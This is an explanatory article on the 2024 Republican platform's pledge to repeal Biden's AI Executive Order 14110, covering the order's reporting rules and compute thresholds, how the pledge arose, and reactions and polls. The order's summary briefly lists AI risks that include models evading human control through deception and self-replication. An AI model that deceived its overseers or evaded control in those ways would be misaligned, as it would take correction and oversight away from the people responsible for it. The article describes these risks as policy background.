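# The 2024 Republican platform's pledge to repeal Biden's AI executive order

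## Biden's 2023 executive order and the promise to repeal it

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to US federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). The following summer the Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal it in its platform for that year's presidential election. In a two-sentence pledge, the party called the order "dangerous" and said that it "hinders AI Innovation". It also complained that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The party outlined its replacement as "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

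These two sentences, the AI clause, appear under the heading "Champion Innovation" in Chapter Three, "Build the Greatest Economy in History", between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space. The platform opens with twenty promises in capital letters, which the party meant to accomplish "very quickly", and none of them concerns AI. The closest are pledges to defend constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, and to cut burdensome regulations. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, the executive committee of the Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's national governing body, voted for the platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted it a week later.

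### What a platform and an executive order are

A party platform is a party's published statement of its positions, which it renews before each presidential election but which isn't binding. The political scientist Marjorie Hershey (2024) explained in *What is a party platform?* that party leaders cannot enforce the platform or even expel a candidate who rejects it, because voters choose the candidates in primary elections. Platforms still help to some extent in predicting what a party will do in office. Hershey pointed to research showing that when one party holds both Congress and the White House, its spending priorities usually match the issues its platform emphasised, and that most presidents make some effort to keep their campaign promises. When they fail, the usual causes are opposition in Congress or a change in events.

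Congress could not easily have blocked the promised repeal. An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and *Executive Orders* (2021), by the legislative attorney Kevin Richards, explains that one has the force of law only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. A later president can generally revoke it by signing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule on what federal contractors must tell employees about joining unions. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

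Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions, but it does not undo everything that agencies have already done under them. An agency that has issued a final regulation must go through the rulemaking process again to remove it, as Divyansh Kaushik of the firm American Policy Ventures pointed out in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024). Revocation also leaves in place the statutes on which an order rests, so a later president could use the same powers again.

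### The reporting requirement

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills thirty-six pages of the Federal Register and has thirteen sections. Most of it assigns tasks to agencies, with deadlines. Section 4.2, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government, affected AI companies most directly.

Biden based this reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The requirement's stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to begin requiring ongoing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that had at least tens of billions of parameters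 (the adjustable numbers inside it) and applied across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had built in safeguards against these uses.

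The company then had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security around the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who copies them can use to run the model), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, meaning deliberate attempts to find flaws in a model and make it misbehave, along with whatever the company had done in response.

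The red-team reports were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, the order required companies to report any tests they had conducted on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim requirement did not oblige companies to conduct such tests.

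A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model's training is finished, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied figures to use until it did. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single arithmetical steps such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

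Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, housed in a single data centre with very fast internal connections. Running at its theoretical peak, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the peak.

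#### A worked example

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text in its training can estimate which side of the line it fell on. The standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies to a range of open models, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token: about two operations to run the text through the model, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

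Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two weeks after the RNC committee's vote. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers gave its size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta reports the same figure. Training the model took a little over a third of the compute that would have triggered the reporting requirement, although Meta judged it comparable to leading models such as GPT-4. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

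The biological threshold applied to far smaller training runs. *UberWeb* puts the training compute of Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, at about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. A developer that used that much compute to train a model on genetic sequences would have had to report it.

#### Disclosure without approval

Section 4.2 required companies to report, but not to obtain a licence or wait before releasing a model, and it gave the government no power to approve a model or block its release. A company whose red-team results looked alarming had to disclose them, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model the same day. Kaushik described the order as largely "information gathering".

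Section 4.2 also covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, this time under emergency economic powers. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose a regulation requiring those companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The requirement could take effect only once the department had completed the regulation.

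### The rest of the order

Outside section 4.2, the order's text in the Federal Register mostly concerns the government's own conduct. Even its instructions on safety standards produced guidance rather than rules. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing, with the aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". Much of the work on advanced models went to the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests them. The order does not mention the institute, so revoking the order would not by itself have closed the institute.

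Biden instructed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to issue binding guidance on agencies' use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Where a system affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to follow minimum practices, which could include checking the quality of its data, testing it for discrimination, telling people that it was in use, and letting them ask a person to review an adverse decision. The order also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, which produces text and images.

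The section headed "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights" directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law where AI was involved, and to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. It directed other departments to write guidance on automated decisions about public benefits, on tenant screening, and on hiring by federal contractors. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so Biden only "encouraged" them to act.

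The order required the Labor Department to publish principles that employers could use to limit AI's harm to workers, covering lost jobs, job quality and surveillance. The department also had to remind employers that they still had to pay for all hours worked when they monitored staff with AI. The order sought faster visa appointments and clearer routes to residence for AI specialists from abroad. It also told the Commerce Department to study watermarking (hidden marks that identify a text or picture as artificial) and other ways to label and detect AI-made content. The government would then label its own official material, but the order did not generally require private companies to label theirs.

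The executive order had many other provisions, including screening of synthetic DNA purchases, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, and a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power.

### What agencies had done by July 2024

The reporting requirement was already in force when the platform appeared. In January, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers and owners of large clusters. The Commerce Department had also proposed, but not finalized, its rule on foreign cloud customers. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces Key AI Actions After AI Executive Order* (2024) covers the next announcement, on 29 April, that agencies had completed every task with a 180-day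 deadline.

The RNC committee voted on 8 July, before the order's 270-day deadline of 26 July. On the day of the deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) declared the 270-day tasks complete too. The AI Safety Institute had published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, and NIST had finished its documents on the risks of generative AI and on secure software development. Agencies had made more than 200 AI-related hires, and over 80 research teams had received computing time or other resources.

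These were the administration's accounts of its own performance, and FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments, as agencies meet more* noted that some details of the July work were not immediately public. The study of downloadable models, for instance, was ready but unpublished. Defense One reported that agencies still had until late September to bring their contracts into line with the new guidance, and that other deadlines ran to June 2025. By the time Republicans promised repeal, many of the order's one-off tasks were finished, but the reporting requirement would continue for as long as the order did.

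### The charges in the AI clause

Republicans did not name the provisions they objected to. When reporters asked, the RNC gave no further information about why the platform called for repeal or which AI policies the party favoured, according to Defense One, and Donald Trump's campaign did not reply. Any link between the platform's clause and specific provisions of the order is therefore an inference from the two texts.

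The platform's charge that the order "Hinders AI Innovation" is a weak description of the order as it stood in July 2024. The reporting requirement's threshold was well above Meta's largest model, and a whole section of the order promotes innovation through research funding, visas and help for small businesses. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. The charge best fits the reporting requirement, which put compliance work on private developers and drew on the Defense Production Act, a law made for national defence. Some technology companies and Republicans were already trying to stop that use of the Act. The charge could also refer to rules that might have followed, since Biden had asked officials to take steps towards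 making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure and had encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules.

The phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" probably refers to the civil rights section and the language of equity throughout the order. Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and he wanted labour unions consulted on AI at work. Whether such aims are radical is a political judgement. The claim that the order imposed them on the *development* of AI is only partly true. Most of the equity provisions governed how agencies, employers and landlords used AI systems. The closest link to development is the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that testers look for. A developer following NIST's guidance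 might therefore have tested a model for bias and had to report the results.

"Dangerous" is the hardest of the charges to interpret. The order itself describes dangers from AI, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. A critic might have meant the president's use of emergency and defence powers without a new vote in Congress, or the risk of slowing American companies while foreign rivals caught up, but the clause contains neither argument.

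The platform's promise of free speech is just as hard to connect to the order. Defense One found that, apart from pushing for watermarking and standards for AI-generated material, the order did not address the moderation of online content, which is the dispute that the mention of free speech suggests. The order refers explicitly to the First Amendment only once, to warn that misuse of people's personal data could chill the exercise of their rights.

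## How the promise reached the platform, December 2023 to July 2024

Donald Trump promised to cancel the Biden order seven months before his party did. On 2 December 2023, when the order was a month old, he spoke to nearly 1,000 people in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, six weeks before the state's caucuses, the first contest for the Republican nomination. "When I'm reelected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order," he told them, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Speech* (2023). In the same sentence he promised to outlaw AI censorship of Americans "on day one". It is unclear from the wording whether that deadline applied to the cancellation, the ban or both.

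The promise took up well under a minute of a speech of about 77 minutes. Trump had just listed things he said his opponents wanted to control, including speech, social media, cars, dishwashers and home heating. When he turned to the order, he complained about censorship and did not mention safety tests, reports to the government or costs to AI companies. He grouped the censorship with other "Biden attacks on democracy and freedom" and blamed it on "radical left Democrats", a phrase very similar to the platform's later "Radical Leftwing ideas".

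Barton (2023), in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*, a long report for the local newspaper, covered Trump's remarks on immigration, health care, China and the 2020 election but did not mention AI. Conservative outlets paid more attention to the promise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* and The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order* both presented it as a defence of free speech. However, The Post Millennial's summary of the order covered hiring AI specialists and using AI in government services, and cited no provision on speech.

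### The claim about Mayorkas

As evidence of censorship, Trump claimed that "just this week" Biden's Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". Trump added that "at least he was honest".

Trump did not say where Mayorkas had admitted this. It was most likely in an interview at a Washington conference on 28 November, four days before the rally. Axios, which hosted the conference, reported in *Mayorkas* (2023) that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was using AI to spot unusual traffic patterns at the Mexican border, which could lead officers to smuggled fentanyl. Investigators were also using it to picture how missing children might look years after they disappeared. Defense One's *DHS aims to lead in fight against 'adversarial' AI* (2023) described the use of AI to search thousands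 of interviews and other reports for patterns and connections. That use is the closest to what Trump described, but Mayorkas presented it as a way to spare investigators slow work, and neither outlet reported that he had connected it with political speech.

Mayorkas did talk about false information. Defense One listed the spread of disinformation, alongside the automated development of biological weapons, among the AI risks that DHS was trying to reduce. He stressed digital literacy as the remedy, meaning education that helps people recognise deception such as phishing messages. Listeners who already believed that officials used "disinformation" as a pretext for censorship might have found this sinister, but it was not an admission. If Mayorkas made one elsewhere that week, Trump did not identify it.

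The accusation was older than both the speech and the order. In testimony to a Senate committee in September 2023, the writer Michael Shellenberger (2023) asked why parts of the US government had "promoted AI for online censorship". He argued that many of the government-funded people and institutions warning about deepfakes (realistic fabricated pictures, video or audio) were also demanding more control over social media. He also asked whether AI could advance free speech instead. The platform took up that idea ten months later, though nothing shows that his testimony inspired it.

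Five days after that testimony, the conservative media site NewsBusters had already used the word "weaponize" about Mayorkas, in *Mayorkas Issues 'Pinky Promise' to Not Weaponize AI Against Americans* (2023). The article responded to a DHS statement that the department would use AI only in ways "consistent with the Constitution". In that statement, DHS publicly denied what Trump said its secretary had admitted. NewsBusters argued that the department's earlier work with technology companies made the promise hard to trust.

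### What the order did about speech

Biden's order gave Mayorkas's department, DHS, a long list of tasks. But it did not tell DHS or any other agency to moderate social media or remove political speech. Cancelling the order would therefore not have ended the practice Trump described, and his promised ban on AI censorship would have needed a separate instruction.

The order's text does give critics some basis for their objections. Its opening section, in the Federal Register, lists disinformation with fraud, discrimination and bias among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen. Its statement of principles, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 14110* (2024), includes a promise to help develop labels and "content provenance mechanisms", which record where a picture or text came from. The stated aim was to let Americans tell whether AI had produced something.

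Labelling a text's origin does not remove the text, so the free-speech objection depends on a platform, perhaps under official pressure, using the label to hide or delete posts. This could happen, since social media companies already used AI for moderation, as the Washington Examiner noted. The Examiner also reported Republican attacks on federal funding for iVerify, a United Nations-backed programme that helps developing countries identify misinformation. But the Biden order did not create either of these policies. Some conservatives still continued to treat the order itself as censorship. MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025) includes it in a list of 57 "censorship initiatives" by the Biden administration, and Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made a related argument in their own report.

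### Objections from Republicans and industry

Other opponents were more concerned about regulation than speech. TIME reported that the trade association TechNet, along with several think tanks and technology lobbyists, had attacked the order since its introduction, saying it could stifle innovation. In its coverage of the Iowa speech, the Washington Examiner reported that some industry experts considered the order performative, with little effect unless Congress backed it, while others called it government overreach.

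The charge of overreach was strongest against the reporting requirement. Some Republicans and technology companies objected that Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand information about commercial software. The disagreement is about what counts as defence. Biden had tied the requirement to models that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and a government can hardly prepare for such a model without knowing it exists. But almost any powerful general-purpose technology has military uses, so the same reasoning could extend an emergency law to much of the economy without a new vote in Congress.

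In *Politics and the Future*, a post published on 14 December 2023, Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that AI should have to behave "within the law and rules of our society" but that governments should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D" (Horowitz, 2023). FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that the order's compute threshold counted. Horowitz did not name the order, but TIME took the remark as an allusion to that threshold. His argument is that the law should deal with what an AI system does, and that the amount of calculation used to train it is not wrong in itself. However, harmful behaviour may appear only after release, while compute is a crude guide to danger that developers can measure beforehand.

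Horowitz wrote that good regulation of the internet in the 1990s had let the industry thrive while protecting consumers, but that misguided regulation of nuclear power had crippled that industry and made climate change worse. He also accused the largest technology companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to protect their own position, and wanted start-ups to have a separate voice in Washington. This accusation is weak as a criticism of the reporting requirement, because the threshold spared small companies and would have applied to the largest developers first, but it makes more sense as a fear about where regulation would go next.

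The post also announced that Andreessen Horowitz would support political candidates for the first time, and that "every penny" would go to supporting those who shared its view of technology or opposing those who did not. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) reported the announcement the same day. Horowitz described the firm as non-partisan and a one-issue voter, so in December 2023 the offer was open to Democrats as well.

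### How far donors explain the clause

By the summer of 2024, part of Silicon Valley had moved towards Trump. In June he said on Logan Paul's podcast that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. "They've never been into doing that," he said, according to TIME. He was probably referring to a San Francisco fundraiser at the home of David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) also describes the fundraiser.

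Trump made the promise twelve days before Horowitz's post and about six months before the fundraising, which rules out the simplest explanation, that donors bought it. He justified it with an argument about censorship that had little to do with investors' complaints. The best-known endorsements came later still, after the platform committee had voted. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reported on 17 July that Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen were backing Trump because they feared that Biden's regulators would crush start-ups, or "Little Tech". Elon Musk and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman endorsed Trump after the attempt on his life on 13 July.

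Donors could still have influenced the promise's wording and placement. The AI clause begins with the charge that the order "hinders AI Innovation". This was the industry's main objection, and Trump had not raised it in Iowa. The clause also appears next to a paragraph on cryptocurrency, under a heading about innovation, and Horowitz's post had named both AI and cryptocurrency among the technologies his firm wanted to protect. These details suggest donor influence, but the party had long campaigned against regulation and could have made the same charge without prompting from investors.

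The few reported details of what donors told Trump do not suggest that they raised the order either. After meeting them, he said on another podcast, *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts, that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him the United States needed more energy to compete with China in AI. Money may have helped to sustain the promise and given it a second justification, but the promise seems to have originated in the earlier argument about censorship.

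### Writing the platform

The campaign wanted a short platform. Platforms tend to grow because lobbyists and activists each try to get a mention. The 2016 Republican platform, which the party reused unchanged in 2020, was long, and its wording on Ukraine had exposed Trump to attacks. In a memo obtained by NPR (*Trump team plans to pare down Republican Party platform ahead of convention*, 2024), Trump's advisers Chris LaCivita and Susie Wiles called for a "streamlined" text that reflected his vision and gave opponents little to use. They also wanted to reject "any special interest influence" that pulled policy away from the campaign's aims. The memo does not prove that no donor had influence, but it makes the AI clause more notable, since anything left in so short a text was there because Trump's team wanted it, or at least did not mind it.

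Formally, a committee with one man and one woman from each state and territory was responsible for writing the platform. In May the RNC (2024) and the campaign announced its leaders. Randy Evans, a lawyer and former ambassador to Luxembourg, was executive director. Russ Vought, who had run the Office of Management and Budget in Trump's first term, was policy director, and Ed Martin, president of the conservative group Phyllis Schlafly Eagles, was his deputy.

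Trump's team drafted the platform. The most likely drafters were a small group under Vince Haley, a campaign speechwriter. Axios' *Trump's new policy wonks are proteges of Stephen Miller and Newt Gingrich* credits Haley and his colleague Ross Worthington with most of the campaign's policy statements, including the first drafts of Trump's policy videos and the accompanying text on his website. The New York Times' *How Trump Dominated His Own Party on a New G.O.P. Platform* (2024) reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Trump himself dictated parts of the platform. No account of the drafting names the author of the AI clause, so it is unknown whether Trump dictated it, a speechwriter adapted it from the Iowa speech, or someone else proposed it.

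The committee met in Milwaukee on 8 July, a week before the convention, and broke with tradition by shutting out the press. Within minutes of the delegates' arrival, staff sealed their phones in magnetic pouches. The delegates were then shown the text, which was nearly three-quarters shorter than the previous platform. Trump told them by phone, "You'll pass it quickly." Within hours, and before getting their phones back, they passed it by 84 votes to 18.

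The Times report describes disputes over the party's direction, including softer language on abortion and the removal of a section on reducing the national debt, but it does not connect the 18 votes against the platform with AI. A delegate who disliked the AI clause would have had only a few hours to read it and little chance to change it. The convention adopted the platform on 15 July. TIME's article dates the adoption to 8 June, a month too early, since NPR reported in July that the committee had yet to meet.

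### The "Make America First in AI" draft

The AI clause promised something "in its place" without describing any policy. The day after the convention vote, The Washington Post reported that Trump's allies were drafting an executive order with specific proposals, including a section headed "Make America First in AI". The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to develop military technology. It would also have ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure systems against foreign adversaries.

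The draft shared two of the Biden order's concerns, testing advanced models and protecting them from foreign rivals. The two differed most over who should be in charge: companies reported their test results to the government under the Biden order, while the draft gave the role to industry-led bodies. Those bodies would have had expertise and close knowledge of the models, but companies would have been overseeing the evaluation of their own products. The Post noted that military contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale stood to gain from the spending, and executives at those companies had ties to the Republican Party. None of the provisions the Post reported dealt with censorship, Trump's initial complaint in Iowa.

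An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute had worked on the draft. The institute, a non-profit led by Trump's former economic adviser Larry Kudlow and other officials from Trump's first term, replied that the document was not its "official position" and that it did not coordinate with any campaign. Trump's campaign did not endorse the draft and sent the Post a link to a 2023 statement that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his campaign.

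The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was also drafting AI policies as part of Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump term. The campaign had distanced itself from that plan as well. Heritage published the plan's main text in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the AI order, so Project 2025 is not the source of the promise to repeal it.

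## Reactions and predictions, July 2024 to January 2025

Neither the party nor the Trump campaign gave reasons for the pledge, so supporters and critics each argued about the part of the order that mattered most to them. On 20 November, after Trump had won the election, the Associated Press (2024) reported that he had still not explained what he disliked about the order, and that his transition team had not answered the agency's emails that week.

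### Burdens on business

Carl Szabo, vice president of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that repeal "would be good for Americans and innovators". He argued that officials should have enforced rules that already cover AI, and that the order instead made them create "new, complex burdens on small businesses" and risked handing America's lead to China.

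Small businesses are a poor example, since they fell below the compute threshold and most of the other provisions assigned work to federal agencies. Szabo's objection makes more sense as a worry about later requirements, because guidance that an agency writes for its own use can become a condition of selling to the government.

Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, who had described the order as mostly information gathering, told Defense One that "a lot of people will actually agree" with it once they look at the details. He also warned that without the information, the government would struggle to design good regulation or legislation later. Anyone who expects some regulation and fears it will be clumsy, as Szabo seemed to, therefore has a reason to want officials to know what companies are building, though this would not persuade someone who wants no AI regulation at all.

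### Presidential overreach

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objected more to how Biden had acted than to what the order contained. He told Defense One that the president had claimed "so much unilateral authority over AI policy" that the platform's response was unsurprising. He said the order had "quickly politicized this issue" and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he said the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree".

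Members of both parties kept working on AI after October 2023. According to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*, a bipartisan group of four senators hosted nine forums on AI in late 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) dates the Senate AI working group's roadmap for legislation to 15 May 2024. By October, committees in both chambers had advanced bipartisan bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law. On 17 December, a bipartisan House task force released a 253-page report with 89 recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) presents it alongside responses from outside groups.

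Congress did not turn this work into a major law. TIME reported in July 2024 that Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it and that any of them was unlikely to pass soon. Thierer may therefore have been right that momentum was lost, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law before the order either. Blaming the order would require evidence of a bill that lost Republican support because of it, and Thierer named none in either statement. The charge that the order politicised AI is stronger, since Republicans were now campaigning against the order, although they chose to make it a campaign issue.

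Ami Fields-Meyer, a former White House adviser who had worked on the order, agreed with Thierer that legislation was needed. Fields-Meyer told TIME that a federal law would bring "a lot more stability" than orders that each new president could reverse.

### Safety and national security

Fields-Meyer was much more critical of the pledge. If the campaign believed that the order's national security safeguards were "radical liberal ideas", Fields-Meyer said, "that should be concerning to every American". Republicans had not specified which ideas they considered radical, so this criticism assumes more than the AI clause states. But they had promised to repeal the whole order, with no exception for reports on biological weapons or cyberattacks, and had not described a replacement for those reports.

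Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies severe risks from AI, called AI safety and national security "bipartisan issues". Trump's record offers some support for this. The Associated Press noted that late in his first term he had signed an order promoting "trustworthy" AI in the federal government, and that his AI policies from those years had carried over into Biden's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) likewise found several provisions in Biden's order consistent with Trump's past statements on responsible AI.

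### Discrimination and rights

David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law defended the order's rules on the government's own use of AI. Brody told Defense One that the order required agencies to test their systems for bias, and that without it they would be "flying blind" about whether those systems worked or were "merely making decisions based on race or sex". Discrimination would still be illegal after a repeal, but the law is hard to enforce when nobody has checked a system for bias. The detailed testing rules were in guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, so Brody's prediction depended on the new administration also withdrawing or rewriting that guidance.

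Brian Chen, policy director of the research non-profit Data & Society, called repeal "an abysmal policy decision". Chen argued that AI was already harming people at work, at the border, and in schools, housing, finance and the criminal legal system. Much of this harm takes place in private companies, where the order mostly offered guidance and coordinated the enforcement of existing law. Chen's examples therefore support new legislation more than they show what repeal would remove.

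Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, ranked the order among the past decade's biggest achievements in AI policy. Scrapping it, Kak told TIME, would "feel like going back to ground zero". Kak also objected to the platform's promise of AI rooted in "Human Flourishing", calling the phrase a subtle but pernicious departure from the established language of human rights and civil liberties.

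The difference between rights and flourishing matters because the holder of a right can demand that a government or company respect it. Flourishing is a goal, and people can disagree about what it consists of and who owes it to whom. A landlord's tenant-screening software could treat one applicant unfairly while its maker argued that it benefited society overall. Kak's reading is open to objection because the AI clause pairs flourishing with free speech, a civil liberty, and the Biden order did not itself create rights that anyone could enforce in court. Two sentences in a platform are also too little to show that the party meant to abandon rights as a standard.

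### What the polls measured

Hendrycks claimed that "poll after poll" showed support for AI safety legislation in both parties. That is largely true of the published polls, but most provide little evidence about support for repeal.

Ipsos (2023) asked 1,120 adults online on 7 and 8 November 2023, about a week after Biden signed the order, how far they supported or opposed ten "proposed policy initiatives around AI". Overall, 76% supported developing standards and tests for safe AI, and 71% supported guidance to stop landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors from using AI to discriminate. *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI*, the company's summary, reported that more than 70% of Republicans and of Democrats supported each of these. This counts against the platform's charge of "Radical Leftwing ideas", if the party meant the civil rights provisions.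 Fewer Republicans supported spending more on AI research (43%) or making it easier for skilled immigrants to come (39%, according to Defense One).

Despite the summary's title, the questionnaire did not mention Biden, the order, repeal, cost or the Defense Production Act. Respondents were judging aims that sound attractive.

Around the time of the platform, TIME published a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. In *New Poll*, the institute lists "pressure lawmakers to take action" as part of its mission. It surveyed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. In each party, 75% preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favoured caution because, according to TIME, the careful option included the benefit of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists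 and foreign adversaries. TIME reported no question about repeal.

The same institute asked about the order in two other polls. Soon after Biden signed it, 69% of 1,132 registered voters supported it and 15% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's*. Among Republicans, 64% supported it. In mid-July 2024, the institute asked nearly 1,000 people about repeal. Robertson (2024) reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump* that 43% of Republicans were in favour, 20 points more than among Democrats. The pledge therefore lacked majority support among Republicans, although some of the remaining 57% were probably undecided. The two results do not show a change of opinion, because the questions were different.

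Trump's original argument, free speech, did poorly in the July poll. Respondents preferred, by 43 points, more secure models that would keep advanced AI from China over less secure ones that might protect free speech. The question was about open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, so it does not measure how many people worried about censorship.

In another of the institute's polls, the answers depended heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that, of 1,228 people surveyed from 19 to 21 January, 48% preferred a ban on building larger AI systems to no regulation, but only 20% preferred the ban to mandatory safety measures. Support for mandatory safety measures was more consistent, with 58% preferring them to a ban and 73% preferring them to no regulation. That support also lasted into 2026, when 64% of Republicans backed a formal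 government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

### Predictions of what repeal would do

Several people made predictions specific enough to check later:

- **Little effect beyond reporting.** An unnamed source at a technology trade association told Defense One that many deadlines had already passed. Apart from the continuing reporting requirement, the impact of repeal would "likely be inconsequential".
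- **Final rules would survive.** Kaushik expected this because removing one takes new rulemaking. Defense One's example was a rule applying non-discrimination requirements in health programmes to AI.
- **Voluntary commitments would fill the gap.** At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, most leading AI companies had agreed to share safety-testing information with governments. TIME therefore thought that ending the legal requirement might not affect national security immediately.
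- **Trump would keep the security provisions.** The law firm Mintz (2024) predicted a week after the election that he would probably repeal the order but might retain parts on national security and defence. He might then build on them with his own order on research and industry self-regulation.
- **The AI Safety Institute would continue.** Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis told the Associated Press there was "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on its work.

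The trade association source made a large exception, because losing the reporting requirement alone could matter a great deal to AI companies and the government. The source also overlooked duties that continued after their first deadline, such as the bias testing Brody defended.

Voluntary sharing is weaker than a legal duty because a company can stop sharing or leave things out. The difference was smaller for test results, since the order's interim rule covered only tests that companies chose to run. The order's requirements to report training plans and the security of model weights would be harder to replace with voluntary commitments.

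Thierer was less confident than West about the institute, calling its future unclear because it had grown out of the order but was not listed in it (*Trump promised to repeal Biden’s AI executive order*, R Street Institute). The institute survived the repeal but soon faced other threats, as Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

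### What the industry asked for

Many technology companies wanted to keep the institute whatever happened to the order. On 29 July 2024, three weeks after the RNC committee approved the platform, more than 45 organisations asked congressional leaders to authorise the institute in law (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress to Authorize U.S*). This would give it more protection, because the executive branch can close an agency that exists only by executive decision, but closing one that Congress has established generally takes another law.

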